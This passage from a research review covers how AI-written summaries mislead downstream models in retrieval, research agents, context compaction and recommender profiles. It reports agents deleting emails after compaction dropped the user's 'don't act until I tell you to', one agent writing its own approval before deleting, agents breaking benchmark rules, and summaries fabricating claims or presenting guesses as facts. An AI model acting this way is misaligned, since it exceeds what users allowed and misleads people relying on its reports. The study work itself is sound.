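Mody compared six ways of preparing the source, including leaving it uncompressed, and always used Qwen2.5-7B as the recommender. The test used 944 ambiguous factual questions from ASQA, each with five retrieved passages, and 976 questions from QASPER about research papers on language processing. The table gives the ASQA results when the target was to keep a quarter of the text. "Unsupported" is the share of claims in the answers that failed the entailment test, and answer quality is based on whether the expected answers appear word for word.

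| Method | Text kept | Emitted precision | Grounded precision | Unsupported by the text the recommender saw | Unsupported by the source | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 44% | 44% | 0.34 |
| Best whole passages | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 37% | 36% | 0.25 |
| Extracted sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 46% | 46% | 0.26 |
| Extracted sentences, near-duplicates merged | 26% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 45% | 46% | 0.27 |
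| RECOMP (written summary) | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 17% | 88% | 0.29 |
| LLMLingua-2 (words deleted) | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 51% | 90% | 0.24 |

RECOMP is an abstractive summariser, meaning it writes new text instead of copying sentences. Its citations scored 0.86 against its own summaries but 0.12 against the source. On QASPER, the scores were 0.55 against the summaries and 0.06 against the source.

When Mody checked claims against the recovered source sentences, 88 per cent were unsupported with RECOMP, twice the 44 per cent with the full text. A developer who checked claims only against the summaries would find just 17 per cent unsupported and think that RECOMP had improved the system. Answers may agree with a summary more often simply because it is short and states its points directly.

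Extracted sentences avoid the gap because the recommender reads text copied from the source. Copying can't create a fabrication, and each sentence keeps its label, so the emitted and grounded checks examine the same words. The LLMLingua-2 result shows that the label matters too. LLMLingua-2 deletes individual words and leaves the rest unchanged, but Mody's set-up didn't record where the surviving words came from, and grounded precision was only 0.10. A version that recorded this might score higher.

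Extracting sentences lowers answer quality, which fell from 0.34 with the full text to 0.32 with half of it, 0.26 with a quarter, 0.19 with a tenth and 0.15 with about a twentieth. RECOMP scored 0.29 with only 8 per cent of the text, so a written summary held far more of the expected answers than copied sentences of similar length. Citation precision doesn't measure this loss, because it checks only the statements in an answer. It also can't detect every distortion caused by missing context. If a program extracts the sentence about "the country" without the one that names the Philippines, the citation is correct but the reader can't tell which country is meant.

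### How far to trust the 0.12

DeBERTa both recovers the source sentences and scores the citations, so its mistakes at the two steps may be related. If it wrongly accepts a sentence as support for a summary, it may also accept that sentence as support for the answer, which would make grounded precision too high. If it wrongly rejects a sentence, grounded precision will be too low. Mody concludes that the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

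The recovery step probably makes the score too low because it requires a single source sentence to entail the whole summary. In one of Mody's examples, a summary states that Virginia has 34 state parks and 17 state forests, and the answer cites it for the number of parks. If one source sentence gives the number of parks and another gives the number of forests, neither entails the summary, so a correct citation gets no credit.

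DeBERTa's judgements also seem inconsistent. The recovery step found a supporting source sentence for about 41 per cent of RECOMP's summaries, and 86 per cent of the citations matched their summaries. If the cited summaries were as easy to trace as the others, the two groups must overlap in at least 27 per cent of cases (86 + 41 − 100). In those cases, a source sentence supports the summary and the summary supports the answer, so the sentence should also support the answer, but only 12 per cent of citations received credit.

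Many of the 88 per cent of RECOMP's claims are probably true statements that the procedure failed to trace, or that one of the models knew from training. If they were all false, RECOMP's answers would hardly score 0.29 when answers from the full text score 0.34.

However, the gap persisted across settings and with a second evaluator. When Mody varied the confidence that DeBERTa needed to accept a source sentence, grounded precision for RECOMP stayed between 0.08 and 0.15. With a larger evaluator, TRUE T5-XXL, emitted precision on 100 of the ASQA questions was 0.78 and grounded precision was 0.13, or 0.14 when TRUE also chose the source sentences. The two evaluators were trained on some of the same data and share the single-sentence rule, so they may make some of the same mistakes. For LLMLingua-2 on QASPER, they agreed on only half of the decisions about which sentences supported the compressed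 text.

No person checked a sample of the citations, so nobody knows what share of the unsupported claims were fabricated rather than true statements that had lost the link to their source. The gap may also differ for other summarisers. RECOMP was among the weakest in KEEP-Bench, where its abstractive version kept all the required evidence in at most 1.4 per cent of cases in any setting. A stronger summariser would probably fabricate less, but a reader would still have trouble checking its statements unless it also recorded its sources.

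### Several documents with one origin

A recorded source helps only if the recommender uses it. Retrieved pages can repeat one weak claim in different words, and a recommender may count each page as separate confirmation. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with 100 scenarios about fictional people and organisations. Seven models treated the repetitions as confirmation in 29 to 96 per cent of scenarios. Five others, including GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, did so in 0 to 5 per cent. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 per cent of claims with independent sources, so they weren't rejecting all claims.

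Jiao and colleagues then gave the worst model a map of which pages cited which, but it still made the mistake in 22 of 30 scenarios. When they gave it an explicit verdict on where the claim came from, it never made the mistake. They recommend that an earlier model work out the origin once and pass on the verdict with a short briefing. This works only if the verdict is right, because the recommending model no longer receives the pages.

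### Research agents that search in loops

A deep research agent searches many times. After each search, it reads the results, summarises what it has found and uses the summary to plan the next search. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, argue that errors in agents can therefore spread through more steps than errors in a single answer, and accumulate as they spread.

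Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tried to measure this with a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. They split each agent's record into single claims and planned actions, and language models checked them one by one. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it, and as misattributed if the cited document didn't support it but another retrieved document did. An action counted as propagation if it seemed reasonable but depended on an earlier false claim. The propagation score is the number of such actions divided by the number of all planned actions:

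H = (actions built on earlier false claims) / (all planned actions)

Zhan and colleagues chose the benchmark's 100 queries to be hard. They ran two open-source agents on about 320 candidate queries and kept the 75 on which these agents made the most errors. They made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail in solvable queries, such as a date, so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions. The error rates are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

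| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Actions built on earlier false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not available |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

Grok has no propagation score because its website doesn't show its plans. The Salesforce agent, the only open-source one of the six, fabricated less than most but cited the wrong document far more often.

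The agents also left out evidence they had found. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages with similar content. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the query, the agents ignored 84 per cent of the small groups and 74 per cent of the large ones, although small and large groups were almost equally relevant. A fact that appears on one page is therefore less likely to reach the agent's summary than one that appears on many, which is similar to the minority-view problem in KEEP-Bench.

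### Is propagation rare, or is the measure narrow?

The percentages in the last column have a different denominator from the others. The 20 runs that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand averaged 155 actions and 286 claims. If the benchmark runs were similar, an agent made 28 to 43 fabricated claims per run and took 0.3 to 2.7 actions based on false claims, or roughly one to eight such actions for every hundred fabrications.

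Liu and colleagues found mostly higher rates for the diagnoses they planted in hospital records, but they counted repetition in the text, which the DeepHalluBench score leaves out. If an agent invents a sales figure, repeats it in three later summaries and puts it in the final report, the propagation score stays at zero unless the figure also changes the agent's plans. The score also excludes omissions, because it can't count actions that never happened. An agent that drops a key fact from its summary may never run the search that the fact would have prompted.

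The detection method may lower the score further. To check an action, the evaluator receives the agent's earlier actions and the most relevant earlier claims. Zhan and colleagues say these claims come from a store of supported claims, which would exclude the false claims an action might build on. Under the published instructions, the evaluator labels each action as supporting the user's goal or deviating from it, and has no label for propagation. The evaluator can name the claim that an action builds on, so a program could check afterwards whether that claim was false, but Zhan and colleagues don't fully explain this step.

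The score is also small compared with the evaluator's own error rate. Two annotators checked the 20 runs in three rounds, and the team revised the evaluator's instructions after each. The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71 per cent to 46 per cent, then to about 4 per cent. The remaining discrepancies were minor, but 4 per cent is more than twice the highest propagation score.

In a second analysis, Zhan and colleagues traced how errors spread between claims. They linked two false claims if the earlier one entailed the later one, and linked a false claim to any action that relied on it. They could do this for only three agents, because the others showed too little of their intermediate work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. The Salesforce agent made fewer of these errors early, and more than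 40 per cent of its errors came in the last third. Upgrading its model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 barely changed that pattern in a test on 20 queries.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that early errors make later steps more vulnerable, but an early error also has more later steps in which to start a chain. If false claims occurred evenly through a run, and each was equally likely to lead to any later one, about 56 per cent of the links would start in the first third. A figure above 57 per cent may therefore be close to what we would expect if early errors were no more likely than others to spread to any given later step. The links also don't prove cause and effect, because an agent that misreads the same page twice can make two matching false claims without copying one from the other.

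In this analysis, Zhan and colleagues found chains of false claims that the propagation score doesn't count. They don't report what share of false claims belonged to a chain, so the analysis can't provide a better propagation rate.

The failed answers give stronger evidence that the score is too narrow. Half of the benchmark's queries have a short correct answer or none, and the agents got between 6 and 40 per cent of these right. A language model searched each failure for the earliest uncorrected error that led to the wrong result. For most of the agents, the most common cause was a fabrication in an intermediate summary. The model was told that the final answer was wrong and to trace it backwards, so it may have found causes too readily, although it could also reply that no error was responsible. A false claim can therefore reach the final answer without changing the agent's search plan,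 and the rates of 0.2 to 1.8 per cent don't include those cases.

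## Agents that continue from a summary of their own work

A research agent can keep an intermediate summary in its context alongside the pages the summary describes. Compaction instead replaces the agent's working history with a summary. The summariser and the recommender are often the same model, which writes the summary and then chooses its next action from it without the history.

### Compaction step by step

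Suppose an agent is sorting a large inbox, and the user has said that it must not delete anything without approval. Compaction has four steps:

1. **Trigger.** The scaffold, which is the software that runs the model and its tools, counts the tokens in the history. It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ α · L, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the context limit and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000.
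2. **Summary.** The scaffold gives the model the history and asks for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a prompt with fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.
3. **Replacement.** The scaffold deletes the history and inserts the summary. Some scaffolds also keep the original task or the last few messages word for word.
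4. **Next action.** The user or the scaffold tells the model to continue, and it chooses a command based on the summary.

The summary is usually much shorter than the history it replaces. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, histories of about 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times longer than their summaries. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries nearly as long as those of the 100,000-token histories, so a longer history loses a larger share of its content. The model also writes the summary without knowing what later steps will need, which is harder in theory too than summarizing for a known purpose.

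Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) add in *Beyond Compaction* that a prose summary loses the links between steps. If the summary records a decision but not the search result behind it, the agent can't check its reasoning.

### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* tested the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The experiment imitates an incident in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent reportedly began, after a compaction, to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta.

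The test inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, so the agent reached the 100,000-token threshold before it had read them all. A user played by a script asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool that deleted emails without further approval. The script told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion.

The team ran the agent up to compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary once with each of five phrases, such as "Keep going", making 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the constraint. One summary restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

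The constraint survived in the summaries behind 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). These rates are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions share 20 summaries. The finding of zero deletions before compaction also comes from only 20 separate runs.

The team then repeated the sessions from the same summaries, but restated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The missing constraint therefore explains many of the deletions, but not all. A summary that describes deletion as the task may mislead the agent even when the user has just restated the constraint.

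### Retention and effective retention

The team also ran a larger test of what it calls *side constraints*, which are user instructions about how to do a task that still apply in later turns. It wrote 15 of them, such as "use metric, not imperial". In each of three settings (chat, tool use and web research), it added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long histories, making 750 cases per setting. *Retention* is the share of summaries that still state the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary did, and a human annotator agreed with it on all 50 summaries checked by both.

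The eight compaction methods retained an unweighted average of 17 per cent of constraints, but they differed widely. Keeping only the last five turns, or deleting individual words, preserved almost none. Four set-ups with open models averaged 9 per cent, and two with GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50 per cent. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0 per cent in web research but only 6.7 per cent in chat. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the choice of methods and is not a good estimate for any particular agent.

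A model may ignore a constraint that is in the summary, or comply by chance with one that isn't. To allow for this, the team gave a model two possible responses after compaction, only one of which obeyed the constraint. *Effective retention* compares the resulting compliance rate with two others:

ER = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀)

Here c₁ is the compliance rate after compaction, c₀ is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and c₂ is the rate when the team adds the constraint after the summary, just before the question. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use setting, these were 58.5, 46.1 and 98.3 per cent:

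ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%

The model complied more than half the time, but mostly because it would have chosen the compliant response anyway.

Much of the shortfall from 100 per cent came from the model's difficulty in following an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier, rather than from compaction. Even when the model had the full history, including the constraint, it complied 65.1 per cent of the time, which is only 36 per cent on the same scale.

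Compaction did much more damage in a more realistic test. For six of the constraints, the model wrote its own reply or tool call instead of choosing between two responses. It complied 73.4 per cent of the time with the full history, 31.8 per cent after compaction, and 27.8 per cent when it had never received the constraint. Compaction reduced the effective-retention score from 63 to about 6 per cent.

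The position of a constraint also affects whether the summary keeps it. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent of the constraints at the start of a tool-use history, 57 per cent of those in the middle and 80 per cent of those in the last user message. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention at the start to 59 per cent but made almost no difference at the end. Users tend to set out their rules at the beginning, where retention was lowest.

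### Storing constraints outside the summary

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve constraints helps, but not enough. In the chat setting, it raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

The team got much better results by giving the job to a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B. It reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated request. It adds any it finds to a list outside the history, and the scaffold attaches this list to every summary. Retention rose to 93.7 per cent for tool use, 95.1 per cent for research and 90.3 per cent for chat. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

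The extractor has an easier task than the summariser because it reads one message at a time. The test also suited the extractor, because the inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which is almost exactly what it looks for. An instruction such as "Don't act until I tell you to" has no such label, so the extractor may miss more constraints in ordinary conversation.

The published procedure adds constraints and skips duplicates, but it doesn't remove constraints that the user has withdrawn. If the inbox's owner later approves the deletions, the list will still contain the original ban. The agent would then have to work out which instruction came last.

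### Benchmark scores can hide lost rules

A developer who checks only whether an agent completes its tasks may not notice that it has lost a rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) measured both task completion and rule retention in one scaffold, OpenCode, with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild command-line programs (ProgramBench) and train small language models (PostTrainBench).

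Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed with the compaction threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted an average of 5 times per run at the lowest threshold and 0.7 times at the highest, while GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times and 2 times. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

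The flat scores are limited evidence, because the team used only three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs of each per setting. The results for the training tasks varied too much to show any effect. The study also compares frequent with infrequent compaction, so it doesn't measure how much compacting lowers scores compared with not compacting.

The rules fared much worse than the scores. ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the reference program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. These three rules appear only in the first user message, which compaction deletes. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. As with repeated summaries of ordinary text, a later summary can't restore what an earlier one has lost.

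GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often and produced more of the later summaries, which may explain some of the increase over successive summaries. All three models omitted rules even though the prompt contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

The study doesn't show that losing a rule made agents break it, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to restate it, in which case the cheating would cause the omission. The inbox experiment gives better evidence that a lost rule changes behaviour, but it covers one model and one task.

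The team also examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents, and extracted 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began. The next summary omitted 19 per cent of them overall. Summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of limits on what to change, such as leaving a certain file alone.

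The overall loss of 19 per cent is far below the 83 per cent in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The SWE-chat constraints concerned the work in progress, whereas that paper inserted constraints at the start of often unrelated histories. The models also differed.

### Files can be read again, but rules may exist only in the conversation

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes the results to the fact that an agent can recover product requirements, but not rules of conduct, from its own files. Most benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" because they set one fixed task and let the agent save its work. In a real session, the user keeps adding instructions that exist only in the conversation.

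This explains why scores can stay high after a poor summary. It doesn't explain why the summaries omit rules more often than features, because the evaluator in the SWE-chat analysis read only the summaries, not the files. The team also suggested that a model writing a summary may concentrate on what it needs to continue the task. That fits the result better, because the model can continue without knowing the rules. Repetition may also contribute, since an agent mentions a feature again whenever it works on that feature, and *Lost in Context Compaction* found that repeated constraints survive more often.

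The team also tried saving the deleted history to a file and putting the file's location in the summary. This did not clearly improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Why CompAct-Bench finds large losses

Chen, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) found in *CompAct-Bench* that a single compaction can seriously harm task performance. Their benchmark has 79 web-search tasks, 96 coding tasks and 25 workspace tasks that involve files and office tools. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They then took one successful run of each task, cut it off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of its actions, and had the model under test condense the history to about a tenth of its length.

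Claude Opus 4.8 continued from each summary three times on the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex did the same on the workspace tasks. Since every summary for a given kind of task went to the same agent, differences in the results reflect the summaries. The table shows the percentage of continuations that completed the task for the four best summarisers, and the average for all twelve.

| Summariser | Search | Coding | Workspace | All tasks |
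|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Average of twelve | 43.2 | 74.2 | 32.0 | 56.7 |

These losses look much larger than those in the October study, but the two studies make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare runs with one compaction to uninterrupted runs that they selected for success, so compaction could not improve the results. The October study compares runs with many compactions to runs with few.

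The limit on actions also matters. If the successful run took 30 actions and the cut came after 22, the continuation gets only eight. An agent that uses four of them to find a function again may run out before it finishes the repair. More than 90 per cent of the failed continuations used up all their actions. In the October study, agents had six or ten hours, so they had time to reread files and redo lost work.

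Scoring widens the gap further, because a *CompAct-Bench* task counts only if the agent completes it, whereas PaperBench and ProgramBench give partial credit. Coding histories cut at 25 per cent also averaged just 2,300 tokens, so their summaries had only about 230. An ordinary scaffold would not compact such a short history.

Some continuations would probably have failed even without compaction. Successful runs of the same task can take different numbers of actions, so even an agent with its full history might exceed a limit based on one of them. Chen and colleagues don't report a test of this, so the average loss of 43 percentage points is an upper estimate of the harm from the summaries.

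Their results nevertheless support the October study's account of files and conversations. As the cut moved from 25 to 75 per cent, average success rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent on coding tasks but fell from 52.9 to 34.6 per cent on search tasks. By the later cut, a coding agent has more of its work saved in files, while a search agent has more evidence that exists only in the history.

Chen and colleagues tested agents that had neither the history nor a summary. Coding agents solved 71.9 per cent of the tasks when they started from the files as they stood at the 75 per cent cut, but only 15.6 per cent when they started from the unedited files with the same number of actions. Search agents, which had no saved work, solved 7.4 per cent.

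*CompAct-Bench* can't measure the loss of rules in the task instruction, because the agent always receives it word for word. The losses it finds are mostly of evidence and progress, whereas the October study found that agents could lose their rules and still score well.

### When a guess becomes a fact

A summary can also misstate how certain a finding is. One *CompAct-Bench* question asks about a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits the merger, but "Emmanuel" is a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept searching and found the right school, Veritas College in South Africa. But GLM 5.3 Flash's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from this summary submitted the wrong answer after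 two actions.

In another case, the question was about an article with seven authors, and the agent had found a promising article with eight. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch. Three ruled the article out, and one only noted the problem. All four led to the right answer. The other eight left open whether the article could still be correct, and with five of those eight, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without answering. An evaluator who checked only whether the summaries mentioned the mismatch would have rated all twelve equally.

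According to GPT-5.6-Sol's annotations of the failed continuations, the summary presented an unresolved guess as settled in 56.7 per cent of those that ended early and 46.0 per cent of those that ran out of actions. It omitted important facts in about 48 per cent of each group. When a fact was missing, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. These are associations among failures, so they don't show how often each error causes failure.

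Compaction prompts may encourage such guesses. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. A summariser given such a prompt makes plans as well as recording events, and after compaction the agent can't tell those plans from facts.

Min and Chen examined OpenClaw-style summaries from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. They found that 67.7 per cent of the unfinished jobs listed in the summaries had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This is unsurprising because tool outputs rarely contain plans, and entries without a source were correct about as often as those with one (90.6 against 92.2 per cent).

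In 29 of the 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the film list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. But the agent might have misread the request even with the full history, so the match between entry and action doesn't prove that the summary caused the error.

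### Source-judged compaction

Min and Chen propose removing unsupported entries before the agent reads the summary. Their method, source-judged compaction, has three stages:

1. The usual summariser writes a summary with separate entries under headings.
2. A program retrieves relevant passages from the tool outputs. A separate model, Jev, estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
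3. The program deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

The method repeats this at every compaction because the summariser keeps producing new unsupported entries. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three runs on AppWorld and OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Pruned summaries |
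|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning recovered more than half of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks. The smallest gain, 2.1 points, amounts to only two of OfficeBench's 95 tasks, and average accuracy in that setting fell by one point. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task. When the summariser judged its own entries instead, results fell below those for ordinary summaries in three of the four settings, although it removed a similar share. Shorter summaries alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

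In one AppWorld task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. When that summary entry was removed because Jev gave it a low score, the agent returned to the original instruction, changed the answer for meditation to "no" and succeeded in every run. However, Min and Chen could trace the failure to an unsupported entry in only four of the ten AppWorld tasks where GPT-5.6 Luna improved most clearly.

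The method can't restore omitted information, and it keeps a wrong conclusion if the entry also contains information from a real source. It can also delete useful entries. In one task, it removed a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three runs.

The risk is greatest in conversations with several user messages. Min and Chen always kept the original instruction in view, so the judge didn't need to count it as a source. In the inbox experiment, compaction deleted the user's message. If the summary had kept "don't act until I tell you to", the same judge might have removed that instruction because no tool had produced it. Min and Chen acknowledge that the method would have to treat earlier user messages as sources, but they haven't tested this.

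Semenov and Dorofeev avoid the problem by never deleting what the user wrote. Their agent divides its work into labelled episodes and records which earlier findings each action depends on. When the context gets too long, a fixed program deletes old material instead of summarizing it, starting with completed actions whose results are saved in files. They report a single session in which an agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. The program relies on the agent's labels, though, so if the agent fails to record a dependency, the program may delete a finding the agent still needs.

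## Product and media recommenders that read generated profiles

Shops and streaming services rank the items in their catalogues to decide what to show each person. Traditional recommenders learn from the behaviour of many users and represent each person as a row of numbers that people can't interpret. Some newer ones have a language model condense the person's history into a written profile, which a ranking model then uses to order the items. The profile is the AI summary, and the ranking model is the AI recommender.

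### From a history to a ranked list

The summariser receives a list of what the user has bought, watched or played, often with dates or ratings, and a prompt to describe their tastes. *HARP* (2026) prompts for three to five main interests, two or three occasional ones, categories the user would avoid and a one-sentence portrait, along with ranking rules based on the profile.

A second language model can read the profile and rank a set of candidate items. Alternatively, a program can convert the profile and each item's description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then ranks items by how close they are to the profile, as in *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026).

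A language model can also condense an item's description and reviews into an item profile. *Offline Reasoning for Efficient Recommendation* (2026) proposes writing both user and item profiles in advance, because generating them while a user waits is slow. An error in an item profile can affect everyone who might be shown the item, while one in a user profile affects only that person's recommendations.

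### How an overstated preference changes the list

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of one Deezer listener's history and the profiles that three models wrote from it. The sample has 15 tracks and 98 plays. Six tracks with Latin genre labels account for 44 plays, and four that seem to be for sleep or relaxation account for 19. Only one track, a song by the Mexican act Sin Bandera, has rock as its main genre. Its other label is Latin pop, and the listener played it five times.

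DeepSeek-R1's profile describes a strong preference for electronic music and a liking for Latin-influenced pop, then adds that the listener's tastes "include rap and rock". It leaves out the relaxation music, perhaps because three of those four tracks had no genre label. Suppose a recommender has to rank three new albums for this listener:

| New album | Plays of tracks in that style | Rank from the play counts | Rank from the profile |
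|---|---|---|---|
| Latin pop | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxation | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| Rock | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The profile turns five plays of one song into a general taste for rock, so the rock album overtakes the relaxation album. The albums are invented, but the listener's ratings fit the example. They gave 4 out of 7 to DeepSeek's profile and 7 to Gemini's, which did mention relaxation music. Another participant complained that about a fifth of the profiles featured a genre they didn't care about, because they had played one track or artist a lot.

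Adding one sentence to a profile can measurably alter a ranking. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to film profiles stating that the user did or did not want a certain genre or sensitive topic. Each test ranked 100 films, half of which matched the topic, and the team measured the probability that a matching film ranked above a non-matching one. When Llama 3.1 8B scored the films, a request for more of a topic raised this probability by 0.048 on average, and a request for less lowered it by 0.027. More emphatic wording had a larger effect, so a summariser that changes "sometimes" to "loves" is likely to move items further.

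The embedding ranker moved films in the wrong direction when the profile expressed a dislike. Stating that the user did not want a topic raised the probability by 0.047, probably because any mention of the topic brought the profile closer to films about it. A list of categories to avoid, like the one *HARP* requests, could therefore backfire with this kind of ranker even if every entry were correct.

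### Defining error when there is no single right item

Recommending amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy is an error, whatever the alternatives. Album recommendations are rarely so clearly right or wrong, because a listener might enjoy all of them or none. Researchers therefore have to define error by the quality of the ranking, its stability or the exposure it gives to different items.

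**Ranking quality.** The usual test hides an item that the person later chose and checks where the system ranks it. A common score is nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), where k is the number of top places that count. With one hidden item at position r, the score is

nDCG@k = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

The hidden item scores 1 if ranked first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. If the listener next played the relaxation album, the profile would have lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.5. But a system also loses points for ranking an equally enjoyable album first if the listener happened not to play it.

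**Stability** is how similar the output is when the system runs twice on the same history. **Exposure** is how often the system shows each item or group of items. One measure of exposure is the popularity gap, the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items the person chose. If a reader chose two books with 100 and 300 earlier readers and the system recommended two with 500 and 700, the gap would be 400.

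Asking users whether they recognise themselves in a profile doesn't replace these tests. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which over 80 per cent of respondents said a generated label matched their watch history very or extremely closely. But when Sguerra and colleagues compared 64 listeners' ratings of their profiles with the quality of the resulting recommendations, they found only a weak relationship for two of the three models and none for DeepSeek.

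A developer can also check the profile against the history. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether enough likes, views and other actions support each interest, and scores invented interests separately from missed ones. It found that language models have trouble counting these actions, which they must do to tell five plays from 44. The benchmark measures only component error and doesn't test whether a better-supported profile leads to better recommendations.

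### Do summaries improve the ranking?

*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka, 2025) compared 23 types of prompt on eight datasets. For each of 1,600 users, a model ranked ten items, including the one the user actually chose next. One method, Summarize-Item, replaced the descriptions of these ten items and the items in the user's history with summaries of 10 to 200 words.

With gpt-4.1-mini, this lowered the average nDCG@3 from 0.458 to 0.428. The score fell from 0.610 to 0.536 for music and from 0.585 to 0.536 for books, relative losses of 12 and 8 per cent. The changes on the other six datasets (films, groceries, clothes, Yelp businesses, news and recipes) were not statistically significant. But the score fell on five of those six, and each dataset had only 200 users, so the harm may extend beyond music and books.

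The effect also depended on the model. Phi-4's score fell from 0.417 to 0.371 with the shorter text, even though the model failed to produce a ranking less often (7.9 per cent of cases, down from 16.6). Llama 3.3, gpt-4o-mini and Amazon Nova Lite showed no significant change.

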